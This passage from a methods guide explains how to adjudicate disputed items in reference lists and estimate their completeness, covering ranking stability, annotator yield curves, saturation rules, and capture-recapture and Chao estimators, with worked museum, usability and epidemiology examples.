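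The three audit rounds together took about a third of the experts' time, less than might be expected. The number of claims needing an expert's attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247 and 182. Auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements gave nearly the same final accuracy, 89.5%, while auditing only a quarter gave 76.2%. The researchers also tried changing an answer only when the expert and an AI auditor both approved. This helped slightly in the second round but made the final result worse by the equivalent of one hidden claim.

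For a reference list, the same idea would mean checking an agent's extra items before counting them as errors. If a tested agent returns a museum that isn't on the list, a checker looks at the evidence, and the team adds the museum if it qualifies before calculating the score. The team also has to rescore every agent it tested earlier. Otherwise, the latest agent gets credit for a museum that counted against earlier agents that returned it.

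### Votes, consensus and expert rulings

A majority vote is the easiest way to settle a dispute, but it improves accuracy only slightly on hard cases. If three experts each independently have a 60.8% chance of being right, their majority is right 66% of the time, well below the 80.4% that one expert reached in the first audit.

Giving more weight to reliable voters helps if voters differ a lot. *Mix and Match* (2018) compared crowd workers' combined judgments of documents with those of experts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Simple majorities agreed with the experts 80% of the time on one collection and 65% on another. A method that estimates each worker's reliability raised agreement to 81% on the first collection and 70% on the second, where the workers varied more.

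Consensus, in which reviewers talk until they agree, gives the team reasons it can write down, but the most confident person may simply win. An expert ruling is faster and more consistent across similar items. In the legal search task that Grossman and Cormack studied, participants could appeal against a judgment, and a "topic authority", one person responsible for the meaning of the request, decided. This method suits a vague rule, because somebody has to decide what the question means, and a vote among reviewers could give different answers for two identical houses. Expertise in literature doesn't help with checking a museum's opening hours, so the team should settle factual errors by the evidence, whoever presents it.

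### Do the rulings change who wins?

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, used TREC, NIST's series of search evaluations, to test whether comparisons of search systems are still meaningful when different judges would produce different lists. For each of 48 topics, the person who had written the topic and two other assessors separately judged the same sample of documents. Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems using many different combinations of their judgments.

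The assessors often disagreed. Of the documents that the topic's writer or a second assessor considered relevant, both accepted 42% for one set of second assessors and 49% for the other. These figures overstate the agreement because the sample contained too many documents that the writer had accepted. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates the overlap across all the pooled documents at about 30% and 35%.

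The rankings nevertheless hardly changed. Voorhees compared them using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

τ = (same order − opposite order) / all pairs

The mean tau was 0.938, so about 3% of the 528 pairs among the 33 systems, or about 16 pairs, changed places. A similar NIST test on question answering compared rankings based on one judge per question with rankings based on adjudicated answers. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.956. NIST's *QA Test Collection* concludes that one judge is as good as expensive adjudication if there are enough questions. Strict rulings on some topics and generous ones on others tend to average out.

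This is a serious argument against elaborate adjudication, at least for someone who has hundreds of questions and only wants to know which system is better. It is much weaker for a single list, because there is nothing to average over. It also doesn't apply to a system's absolute score, which changes with the assessor, as Voorhees notes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. Saying that an agent found 80% of the writers' museums, or that a list is complete, is a claim about an absolute score.

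Rankings of newer search systems may also be less stable. Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer systems and found a mean tau of 0.897, but some systems based on large language models moved a lot in the ranking. They suspect that years of development against the same judgments have fitted some systems to one group of judges' opinions. A reference list that many developers use could have the same problem if agents learn that it excludes shared houses.

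### Acceptable but not required

For some disputed items, either answer would be unreasonable to hold against a searcher. The team can put these in an optional class, which the scorer ignores. If G is now the set of required items, O the set of optional ones and S the submitted list, the formula for recall stays the same and

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S \ O|

where S \ O means the submitted items that are not optional. Suppose 40 museums clearly qualify and four more are houses that two writers shared. Two agents each return 32 of the 40 and two bookshops, and the first agent also returns the four shared houses. Their F1 scores depend on how the team treats those houses:

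| Treatment of the shared houses | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do not qualify | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qualify | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Optional | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ruling a disputed item in or out decides which agent wins, even though both did equally well on everything the question made clear. Putting the item in the optional class gives them the same score.

Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar as a future extension, in which "core" and "peripheral" answers would count for different amounts. Ignoring the optional items is simpler, and it avoids having to decide how much each one should count. Extra grades also give judges more to disagree about. In Parry and colleagues' study, agreement among the judges was lower in every group on a four-grade scale than when the researchers reduced the same judgments to relevant or not.

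The optional class could become a place to put every item that nobody wants to investigate. An agent would then gain nothing from finding the storyteller's schoolhouse, which has no website and is hard to verify. The class should contain only items whose facts are known and whose membership depends on a reasonable reading of the rule. Pluto doesn't belong in it if the question asks for the planets of the solar system, because there is an official definition, and Gupta and colleagues count Pluto as an error. A museum that may have closed doesn't belong in it either, because a phone call could settle whether it has.

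## Reading the number of new items each annotator adds

Once the team has settled which items belong, it can go back to the incidence table and count each annotator's marginal yield, the number of items they add to what earlier annotators found. On a graph of the union's size against the number of annotators, each annotator raises the curve by their marginal yield. If the marginal yields shrink to almost zero, the search has reached saturation, meaning that more searching of the same kind would add hardly any new items.

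The trouble is the word "earlier". Annotators who work separately have no natural order, and the order can change the curve completely. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, in *Is What You See What You Get?*, had four researchers separately watch the same 16 recordings of people trying to book a flight on an airline's website. The researchers listed the problems they saw, and their lists contained 14, 17, 21 and 26 of the 38 problems in the final union. The article also gives the number of problems that each pair had in common, which is enough to reconstruct the yields in any order to within a problem or two:

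| Order, by length of list | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26, 21, 14, 17 | 26 | 7 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 17, 14, 21, 26 | 17 | 4 | 6 to 8 | 9 to 11 |

Both rows use the same lists and differ only in whether the most experienced researcher, who found 26 problems, comes first or last. The search looks almost finished in the first order, but in the second the last person adds more than the two before.

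### Averaging over every order

We can fix this by averaging over all possible orders. Four annotators can be ordered in only 24 ways, but ten can be ordered in more than three million, so ecologists used to have a computer shuffle the order many times and average the results. Colwell, Mao and Chang (2004), in *Interpolating, Extrapolating, and Comparing Incidence-Based Species Accumulation Curves*, give a formula that makes the shuffling unnecessary. Their tables of which species occur in which plots of land have the same form as a table of museums and annotators.

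Let m be the number of annotators, S(m) the size of their union, and S(k) the average union of k of them. Then

S(k) = S(m) − Σ fj × C(m − j, k) / C(m, k)

where the sum runs over j from 1 to m, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, or zero if k is larger than n.

A group of k annotators misses an item that j annotators found only if all k come from the m − j people who didn't find it. There are C(m − j, k) such groups out of C(m, k), so the fraction C(m − j, k)/C(m, k) is the share of groups that miss the item. Multiplying this share by fj and summing over j gives the average number of items a group misses.

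In the running example, m = 4 and f1 to f4 are 12, 10, 10 and 8. Four annotators form six pairs. Three of those pairs miss any given singleton, and one pair misses any given museum with two finders. The average pair therefore misses 12 × 3/6 + 10 × 1/6 = 7.7 of the 40 museums and finds 32.3. The whole curve is:

| Annotators | Average union | Average yield of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
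| 2 | 32.3 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 37.0 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 3.0 |

The final yield has a simpler formula. Setting k = m − 1 makes C(m − j, k) equal to 1 for singletons and zero for everything else, while C(m, m − 1) equals m. So

S(m) − S(m − 1) = f1 / m

This also follows without algebra, because whoever comes last adds exactly the items that nobody else found, which are that person's singletons. Each annotator comes last equally often, so the average number of items added last is the total number of singletons divided by the number of annotators, here 12/4 = 3. A fifth annotator from the same pool, working in the same way, should add about three museums or slightly fewer, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only twelve singletons.

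For the airline website, the averaged yields are 19.5, 8.3, 5.7 and 4.5, a smoother and more believable curve than either row of the earlier table. But averaging hides differences between annotators. Colwell and colleagues show this with two invented tables that both have f1 = 4 and f2 = 2. A similar example with museums would have two teams of four annotators. In the first team, each annotator finds two museums, one of them a singleton. In the second, one annotator finds all six museums, another finds two of the same six, and the other two find nothing. Both teams have averaged yields of 2, 1.7, 1.3 and 1, even though one annotator in the second team found every museum. A team should therefore report each annotator's singletons next to the averaged curve.

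### A curve that is far from flat

Saracevic and Kantor's experiment provides a real curve, because five outside searchers worked separately on each of 40 questions. Saracevic and Kantor report that one searcher alone found 1,370 of the relevant or partially relevant items, two found 314, three found 153, four found 53, and all five found 7. Since the formula only adds and multiplies these counts, we can apply it to all 40 questions at once:

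| Search | New relevant items, all questions | New relevant items per question |
|---|---|---|
| First | 541 | 13.5 |
| Second | 425 | 10.6 |
| Third | 352 | 8.8 |
| Fourth | 305 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 274 | 6.9 |

On average, about half of the items the fifth searcher found were new, compared with 13% for the fourth museum annotator. A team that stopped after five searches would be stopping while each search was still adding many new items.

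Adding the four searches by project staff flattens the curve only slightly. With all nine searches there are 1,715 relevant singletons, so the last search adds 1,715/9 ≈ 191 items on average, or nearly five per question. Part of this yield may be due to the taped problem statements that the staff had for some of their searches.

### Settle the disputes before counting

Rejecting items can substantially change the end of the curve, because false finds are often singletons. If the team rejects four of the twelve museum singletons, f1 falls to 8 and the last annotator's average yield falls from 3 to 2. If it instead rejects four museums that were each found by two annotators, the last yield stays at 3.

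In the airline study, the merged list had 61 entries before the researchers removed 23 that they considered design suggestions or harmless observations. Each of the 23 had been reported by only one researcher, though not always the same one, so the removal cut the number of singletons from 41 to 18 and the last yield from 10.3 to 4.5. A curve plotted before the removal would have made a fifth viewer seem likely to find twice as many problems as the final count suggests.

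Sauro and colleagues describe looking for non-issues among the entries that appeared on only one list. If checkers examine only these singletons, they will remove false finds made by one person but keep those made by two, which makes the curve look flatter than it should. A museum team can check singletons more carefully, but it should apply the same rule for what belongs on the list to every entry in the combined list.

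### Per annotator, per hour or per query

A yield per annotator is hard to interpret if annotators do different amounts of work. Suppose that four people search one after another, without seeing the earlier lists, and the team records their hours:

| Annotator | New museums | Hours | New museums per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Third | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
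| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

Per annotator, the search is running dry. Per hour, the fourth person was twice as productive as the third and simply stopped early.

Colwell and colleagues found a similar reversal in two Costa Rican forests, one old and one regrown, where researchers had recorded young trees in 100 plots each. When they compared equal numbers of plots, the number of species did not differ significantly. But the regrown forest had 5.1 young trees per plot and the old one only 1.8. When they compared equal numbers of trees, the old forest clearly had more species.

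The right unit for measuring yield depends on the decision. Yield per annotator is useful for deciding whether to hire another person for a similar job, and yield per hour for deciding whether the job is worth the wages. In Saracevic and Kantor's experiment, an outside search averaged about half an hour, so the fifth search was still producing roughly 13 new relevant items per hour. Yield per query is useful when each query costs money, but a query that returns ten results isn't comparable with one that returns a thousand.

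Dividing total finds by total effort is a mistake. Colwell, Chao and colleagues (2012), in *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction*, warn ecologists never to rely on such ratios, because the number of species doesn't grow in proportion to effort. If each museum annotator works for ten hours, one annotator finds 2.35 museums per hour and the team of four finds 1.0 per annotator-hour, although the museums are the same. It is better to compare two countries or teams by their average unions after equal effort.

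### The usability formula

People who test software for usability problems, meaning features that confuse users or slow them down, have long used a formula to predict the curve. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to data from eleven studies. In some, experts inspected a design. In others, researchers watched people use it. If N is the number of problems and p the chance that one evaluator or test user reveals an average problem, the number found after n of them is

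Found(n) = N(1 − (1 − p)^n)

Each new evaluator adds 1 − p times as many new problems as the one before. With the averages from the studies, N = 41 and p = 0.31, the first five evaluators add 12.7, 8.8, 6.1, 4.2 and 2.9 problems, and together they find 84% of the total.

The formula can also be used to decide when to stop adding evaluators, which is when the next one would cost more than their expected finds are worth. Nielsen and Landauer calculated this for a medium-large project, assuming that an expert costs $600 and finding a problem saves $15,000. The sixteenth expert is expected to find 0.049 new problems, worth about $730. The seventeenth would find about $500 worth, so the project should stop at sixteen. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop if the predicted yields are right.

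The formula treats all problems as equally easy to find, so its predictions tend to be too low at the end of the curve. Nielsen and Landauer know that some are harder to find, but argue that adding up random processes with different rates gives another process of the same kind. That is true of the total number of sightings, including repeats, but not of first sightings, because the easy problems soon run out and the remaining ones are harder than average. Colwell and colleagues point out that the equivalent curve in ecology is a special case in which every species has the same chance of turning up.

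Nielsen and Landauer show how to calculate p and N from the average results for one and two evaluators. For the museums this gives

p = 2 − 32.3/23.5 = 0.62

N = 23.5/0.62 = 37.7 (without rounding p)

The predicted total is smaller than the 40 museums the team has already found. The formula also predicts that the fourth annotator will add 1.2 museums, while the actual average is 3. For Saracevic and Kantor's searches, it predicts 206 new items from the fifth search instead of 274.

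A formula that fits the whole curve better may still be wrong at the end of it. For the largest system in Nielsen and Landauer's data, an office suite, tests with 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which turned up with only one user. The last user therefore added an average of 76/15 = 5.1 new problems, but the formula with their fitted values, N = 166 and p = 0.12, gives about 3.3. They recognize that the large number of problems seen with only one user suggests more remain, and they advise averaging over different orders of users before fitting the formula.

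### How much evaluators differ

The formula also assumes that every evaluator finds the average number of problems. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that the average agreement between two evaluators of the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. Agreement is the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number at least one of them found.

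We can convert agreement into a marginal yield. If two lists are equally long and their agreement is J, the share of the second list that is new is

(1 − J) / (1 + J)

At 65% agreement, 21% of the second evaluator's list is new, and at 5% agreement, 90% is new. The second point on the curve can therefore vary widely, so a value of p from another study is a poor guide to how many annotators a team needs.

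Some of this variation arises because the evaluators did different things. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results and found a median agreement of 27%, but 59% when evaluators had watched the same test users. Even when evaluators watch the same sessions, later ones can still add many new problems. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. They found 93 problems, 46% of which only one evaluator had noticed, so the last evaluator added about 11 new problems on average.

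Experienced evaluators still report different problems. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) gave recorded sessions to 19 experienced professionals in two groups. Each person reported, on average, about a third of the problems their group reported. Sauro explains that this share is inflated in small groups, because one evaluator working alone always finds 100% of the pooled problems and two must average at least 50%, however careless they are.

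### The interview rule

Researchers who conduct open-ended interviews have a similar question about when to stop. They label each theme in an interview with a code and look for the point at which new interviews produce few new codes. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a stopping rule with three settings:

- the base size, which is the number of interviews at the start whose codes form the denominator;
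- the run length, which is the number of consecutive interviews in which to count new codes;
- the threshold, which is the largest acceptable ratio of new codes to base codes.

In their invented example, the first four interviews produce 37 codes, and the next four add 4, 3, 1 and 0. With a run length of two, the ratios are (4 + 3)/37 = 19%, (3 + 1)/37 = 11% and (1 + 0)/37 = 3%. The last ratio is below the 5% threshold, so the researchers stop after eight interviews. They report saturation at six interviews, with two more to confirm it.

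The rule needs no assumptions about probabilities, and anyone can apply it while the work is still going on. To see how much it would miss, Guest and colleagues drew random sequences of interviews from three completed studies, 10,000 times each. These are the median results for a base of four and a run of two:

| Study | Codes in the full study | Found when new codes fall to 5% or less | Found when a run adds nothing |
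|---|---|---|---|
| 40 men on seeking health care | 93 | 78% | 87% |
| 48 mothers on medical research in pregnancy | 85 | 79% | 87% |
| 60 women at higher risk of HIV | 55 | 64% | 69% |

Even after two interviews in a row added no new code, 13% to 31% of the known codes were still unfound. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the simulation could draw the same interview more than once, and a repeated interview never adds a code. With 40 interviews to draw from, about half of all sequences of eight contain a repeat. But the percentages also exclude any codes that only larger studies would have found.

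Missing a fifth of the codes may be acceptable in an interview study, where the most common themes tend to come up early and matter most. It is a poor result for a reference list, because the point of using several annotators is to find the obscure museums. The rule also doesn't suit small teams, since with a base of four and a run of two, a museum team would need six annotators to calculate the first ratio. Saracevic and Kantor's five searches are only enough for a base of four and a run of one, which gives 274/1,623 = 17%, well above the threshold.

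A percentage threshold also allows more new items as the list gets longer. If the base has 40 museums, two new annotators can add at most two between them and still meet the threshold. If it has 400, they can add 20, but a team that has just found 20 more museums should probably keep looking. For a reference list, it seems better to set the limit as a number of items and to look at what kind of items the last annotators added.

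### Curves that flatten too early

A curve can also flatten because the searching got worse. For example, if a fifth person joins the museum team and submits an empty list, there are still twelve singletons, but the last yield falls from 12/4 = 3 to 12/5 = 2.4. A fifth person who finds only the eight famous museums that everyone else found has the same effect. Averaging over orders doesn't help, because every order includes the weak list.

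If all the annotators are weak in the same way, the curve can level off too low. Three groups inspected one of the systems in Nielsen and Landauer's data, a telephone banking service. The fitted curve levels off at 12 problems for evaluators without usability training, and at 16 for both usability specialists and specialists who also knew about telephone systems. The tenth untrained evaluator would have added only about 0.3 of a problem, so the untrained group would have seemed almost finished while missing a quarter of what the specialists could find.

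Fatigue has a similar effect within one person's search. If an annotator finds 8, 5, 3 and 1 new museums in four consecutive hours, then four more in the first hour of the next morning, the earlier decline was probably due to tiredness rather than saturation. Comparing a rested hour with a tired one is an easy way to check. If several annotators work the same exhausting schedule, they may all stop before reaching the village websites, and there will then be few singletons to indicate that museums are missing.

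A shared source can flatten the curve even when every annotator is skilled and rested. If they all use the search engine that covers only 20 of the 40 qualifying museums, and each finds a random half of those 20, the first four annotators are expected to add 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 new museums. The eighth is expected to add fewer than 0.1, although half of the qualifying museums are still missing.

The number of new items each annotator adds can fall even faster when annotators copy from the same list. In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) paid online workers to name members of various sets. Workers naming members of the United Nations often listed them alphabetically, sometimes after a few large countries. If every worker copied the first 20 names from an alphabetical list, the second worker would add nothing, even though more than 170 countries would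 still be missing.

Search engines are designed to put the best results first, so an annotator finds fewer relevant items per page as they read on, even if many relevant items are missing from the results. Foote, Grant and Biron (2024), in *A global dataset of salmonid biomass in streams*, screened 1,011 results from the database Web of Science in order of relevance. They accepted 26 of the first hundred and about 4 of the last hundred, and judged the final rate low enough to end the search.

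The database search produced 146 studies. The reference lists of the included studies produced another 94, or 39% of the final 240. The database began in 1979, and 35 of the additional studies were too old to be in it. The other 59 dated from 1979 or later, so either the database lacked them or the search terms did not match them.

Foote and colleagues had also tested whether their search recovered every relevant study from a preliminary search, and it did. But both searches used the same database, so the test could not detect studies missing from that database.

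## Estimating how many items are still missing

The averaged curve estimates how many museums one more annotator would add. To estimate how many are missing altogether, a team also needs to know how likely its annotators were to find a museum, which it can infer from how often they found the same ones.

### Two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. For searchers, the museums on A's list are the marked fish. Let n1 and n2 be the lengths of A's and B's lists and let m, in this formula only, be the number of museums on both. B found a share m/n1 of A's museums. If B was just as likely to find any other museum, B's whole list is the same share of all N qualifying museums:

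n2/N = m/n1, so N = n1 × n2 / m

If searchers A and B each find 24 museums and 16 are on both lists, the estimated total N is 24 × 24/16 = 36. The two lists together contain 32 different museums, so about four are missing.

If B also copies A's whole list, B has 32 museums, the overlap is 24, and the estimate is 32 × 24/24 = 32, which implies that nothing is missing. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* gives a related warning that both catches must come from the real world, not from the collection whose completeness is in question. An annotator's recheck of the merged list therefore doesn't count as a second catch.

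The formula is unstable when the overlap is small. Suppose that 40 museums qualify and A and B each find ten of them at random. They should have 2.5 in common on average, but luck matters a great deal. Chapman's correction reduces the problem:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

It works as if both annotators had found one extra museum, which the final −1 then removes.

| Museums on both lists | Simple estimate | Chapman's estimate |
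|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (division by zero) | 120 |
| 1 | 100 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 23.2 |

Chapman's estimate averages 39.3 over every overlap that chance could produce, close to the true 40. The estimate from a single pair of short lists can still be badly wrong. For the lists of 24, the correction lowers the estimate only from 36 to 35.8.

Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues (2021) checked such an estimate against other evidence in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*. Belgium's reference centre had 11,017 usable records of Salmonella cases, a smaller network of laboratories had 4,548, and 3,869 cases were in both. Chapman's formula gives a total of 12,950 diagnosed cases, of which the centre had recorded 85%. The researchers also asked the country's laboratories how many cases they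 had diagnosed in 2019, and 116 of 121 took part. Based on their answers, the centre's coverage was 83%.

These figures exclude records without a birth date, sex or postcode, which the researchers could not match. Including them as unmatched cases raised the estimated total to 15,350. If the centre had 85% of all cases, the total would be about 14,500. Most of the difference probably comes from patients in both databases whose records the researchers could not match.

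According to Van Goethem and colleagues, the method assumes that the matches are correct, the population doesn't change during the count, a given source is equally likely to find every case, and the sources are independent. They consider the last two assumptions unlikely to hold fully in health care, and these are unlikely to hold fully in searching too.

### When the overlap is misleading

Take 100 qualifying items and two annotators who each find 70. The expected results below use the miss rates from the earlier examples, in which the annotators find the same items hard or have opposite weaknesses:

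| Items that are hard to find | On both lists | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both annotators | 53 | 92.5 | 5.5 | 13 |
| None, all are equally hard | 49 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Different for each annotator | 45 | 108.9 | 13.9 | 5 |

The estimate falls to about 92 when the same items are hard for all the searchers to find, and rises to about 109 when the items that are hard for one searcher are easy for another. A team that used these estimates to choose between methods would choose the wrong one.

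Researchers who search for medical studies have been interested in the method for decades. Spoor and colleagues applied it to the completeness of literature searches in 1996, and Kastner and colleagues proposed it as a stopping rule in 2009. We can test it on the databases that Bramer and colleagues compared, because their 58 reviews included known references that the searches had missed. The counts below come from their rounded percentages:

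| | Embase and MEDLINE | Embase and Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| References found by each | 1,500 and 1,376 | 1,500 and 601 |
| References found by both | 1,255 | 531 |
| Estimated missing | 24 | 128 |
| Actually missing, at least | 210 | 260 |

The "at least" row includes the 84 references that no database search retrieved. For Embase and MEDLINE, the estimate is off by a factor of almost nine. Google Scholar found far fewer references than MEDLINE, but pairing it with Embase gave a much better estimate because its misses overlapped less with Embase's. High overlap between two good databases is therefore weak evidence that a literature search is complete.

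Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, used the method to check how completely they had matched studies in published reviews to records in PubMed, a medical database. They estimated that their three matching strategies had together retrieved 98.8% of the records. This is more plausible than a similar figure for an open search, because most citations contain enough detail to identify the paper. But a badly garbled citation could cause more than one strategy to fail, in which case 98.8% is too high.

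### What a third list adds

With only two lists, a team can't tell whether the annotators' misses are related, because it doesn't know how many museums both missed. A third list helps, because some of the museums on it will be ones that both A and B missed. Suppose that C also finds 24 museums:

| | C found | C missed |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A and B | 12 | 4 |
| Found by A only | 4 | 4 |
| Found by B only | 4 | 4 |
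| Found by neither | 4 | ? |

The two-list formula can also be written as

missing = (A only × B only)/both

Among C's finds, this predicts that A and B both missed 4 × 4/12 = 1.3 museums. They missed four, three times as many. For the museums that C missed, the formula predicts 4 × 4/4 = 4 in the empty cell. If A's and B's misses are related in the same way there, the true number is more like 12, and the estimated total rises from 40 to 48. With counts this small, moving one museum to a different cell would change the result a lot.

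Epidemiologists usually make this kind of adjustment with log-linear models, which fit the number of cases in every combination of lists and can include a term for each pair of related lists. Bailly, Daurès and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, point out that these models don't distinguish between related sources and patients who differ in how easily any source finds them. For example, severe cancers are more likely to be recorded than simple ones.

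Bailly and colleagues estimated how many breast cancers a French regional register had missed in 2008 among patients aged 50 to 75. The register held 729 cases, and adding the records of hospital team meetings and a screening programme brought the known total to 787. A log-linear model estimated 791 cases in all. The researchers also used models that let the chance of being found vary between patients. They averaged the results, giving more weight to models that the data supported better, and got an estimate of 803.

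The two totals differ by only 1.5%, and the register looks about 91% or 92% complete with either. But the first total implies that four cases were missing from all three sources, and the second implies 16. A team making a reference list cares about the number of missing items, and estimates of that number can differ greatly even when the totals are close.

### Chao's lower bound

With several annotators, a team can use the f-counts instead of comparing every pair of lists. The statistician Anne Chao showed that singletons and items with two finders are enough to calculate a minimum for the number of missing items. With m again the number of annotators, the formula is

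missing ≥ ((m − 1)/m) × f1² / (2 × f2)

To see where this comes from, let p be an item's capture probability, assume for now that it is the same for every annotator, and let r = p/(1 − p) be the odds of finding the item. The chance that all m annotators miss it is w = (1 − p)^m. The chance that exactly one finds it is m × w × r, and the chance that exactly two do is m(m − 1)/2 × w × r². Adding these up over all qualifying items gives the expected counts, where f0 is the number of missing items:

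f0 = Σ w

f1 = m × Σ wr

f2 = m(m − 1)/2 × Σ wr²

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, the same fact that lies behind Eckhardt and Lee's result. Applied to r, with each item weighted by w, it gives

Σ w ≥ (Σ wr)² / Σ wr²

Replacing the three sums with the counts gives Chao's formula. The two sides are equal only if every item is equally easy to find. If some are harder to find, the true number of missing items is higher than the formula's estimate, by an amount that can't be calculated from the counts alone.

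For the museums, m = 4, f1 = 12 and f2 = 10, so at least 0.75 × 144/20 = 5.4 are missing. This number depends heavily on a few entries:

| Incidence table | f1 | f2 | Union | Missing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first counted | 12 | 10 | 40 | 5.4 |
| Essayist's flat counted twice | 14 | 9 | 41 | 8.2 |
| Two different "Poet's Houses" merged | 10 | 11 | 39 | 3.4 |
| Four false singletons rejected | 8 | 10 | 36 | 2.4 |

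One unnoticed alias raises the estimate by half, and one wrong merge lowers it by more than a third. Even if every entry is right, the counts are so small that chance matters, and the usual 95% interval around 5.4 runs from about 1 to 21. "At least 5.4" therefore describes the formula's average result, and this team could be missing fewer items.

Chao's formula assumes that all annotators are equally likely to find a given item, and its minimum can be too high when they aren't. In the 100-item example with opposite weaknesses, the formula gives a minimum of 13.9 missing items when only five are missing. The French cancer data may have a similar problem, because the register found 729 cases while the other two sources had 636 between them, including repeats. Of the 787 known cases, 317 were in one source and 362 in two, so the formula gives a total of at least 880, well above both published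 estimates. A team that has given its annotators very different methods shouldn't treat the formula's result as a lower bound.

### Four more searches for each question

Saracevic and Kantor's experiment provides an unusual check on the formula, because four more searches followed the five outside ones. The outside searchers' 1,897 relevant or partially relevant items included 1,370 singletons and 314 items with two finders, so the minimum number missing is

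(4/5) × 1,370² / (2 × 314) ≈ 2,390

The searches by project staff then brought the total to 2,791, which means that they found 894 items the outside searchers had missed. This was more than a third of the predicted minimum. With all nine searches, f1 = 1,715 and f2 = 515, and the formula gives another 2,540 or so still missing:

| Searches per question | Items found | Missing, at least | Total, at least |
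|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,897 | 2,390 | 4,290 |
| 9 | 2,791 | 2,540 | 5,330 |

The lower bound on the total rose by about 1,000 after the extra searches. We would expect this if the outside searchers rarely found the harder-to-find items, since a lower bound can rise as more of those items appear. Five searches were enough to show that most of the material was probably missing, but not how much.

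The staff searches weren't independent, however. Repeated searching by the same people tends to increase the overlap and lower the estimate, while new starting material, such as the taped problem statements, tends to do the opposite. The counts also combine 40 questions, so we can't use them to judge whether the search for a particular question was nearly complete.

Treating the five outside searches as one list and the four staff searches as another gives a much lower total. The outside searchers found 1,897 items and the staff found 1,691, with 797 found by both, so the two-list estimate is 1,897 × 1,691/797 ≈ 4,020. This estimate would be too low if some items were easy for both groups to find and others were hard for both.

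### Coverage is not completeness

Another approach asks how likely the next find is to be new. Let n be the total number of finds, including repeats. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is f1/n, and coverage is what remains:

C = 1 − f1/n

The reasoning is similar to that for the last annotator's average yield. If we remove one find at random and treat it as the next to arrive, it is new only if nobody else found that museum, which is true of f1 of the n finds. The museum table has 94 finds, 12 of them singletons, so the chance that the next find is new is 12/94 = 13%, and the coverage is 87%.

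*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves an error bound for this estimate and cites a sharper one by Robbins, which limits the mean squared error to at most 1/n. For 94 finds, the typical error is therefore at most about ten percentage points. The result holds for any number of existing items, even infinitely many. It assumes that each find is an independent draw, but a museum annotator lists each museum only once.

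Coverage gives more weight to museums that are easy to find, so a team with a coverage of 87% may have found fewer than 87% of the museums. Suppose that 20 famous museums account for 98% of what annotators find and 20 obscure ones account for the other 2%. A team that has found only the 20 famous ones has a coverage of 98% but a recall of 50%.

If every museum were equally easy to find, coverage and completeness would be the same, and the total would be the number found divided by C. Ecologists also use the jackknife, which repeatedly leaves out one sample to see how much the number found falls. *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, by Luggen, Difallah and colleagues, gives formulas for two versions. The first amounts to taking the number found and adding the average last yield m − 1 times, which gives 40 + 3 × 3 = 49 museums. The second also uses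 f2.

| Method | Estimated number of museums |
|---|---|
| Chao's lower bound | 45.4 |
| Number found divided by coverage | 45.9 |
| First-order jackknife | 49.0 |
| Second-order jackknife | 51.7 |

The estimates of how many items are missing range from 5.4 to 11.7, although every method uses the same incidence table. The close agreement between the first two is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since both rely mainly on the singletons.

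Luggen and colleagues applied such estimators to Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. They treated each month as a sample and counted an item as found if an edit mentioned it. Some estimators overestimated the total when editors imported many items at once. A museum annotator who uploads a whole directory could cause the same error.

### Paying a crowd to name every country

Trushkowsky and colleagues tested these methods on two sets of known size and one of unknown size. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one cent for each item they named. Workers could submit as many items as they liked and did not see previous answers. The researchers ran the task nine times for the 50 US states, five times for the 192 members of the United Nations and once for ice cream flavours. They cleaned and checked the answers by hand.

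Their preferred estimator was Chao92, which starts from coverage and adds a correction for items that come up unequally often:

N = D/C + f1 × γ²/C

Here D is the number of distinct items found. The coefficient of variation, γ, is the standard deviation of the items' probabilities divided by their mean, so it is zero if every item is equally likely to be named. The researchers estimated γ from the f-counts.

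For the states, γ averaged 0.53 and the method worked well. The estimate was stable and near 50 after 150 answers, while collecting all the states took an average of 225. For the countries, γ was 0.73, and an estimator that ignored the differences gave totals that were clearly too low. Chao92 did better on average, but its estimate rose above 192 midway through the experiment before falling again, and individual runs varied considerably.

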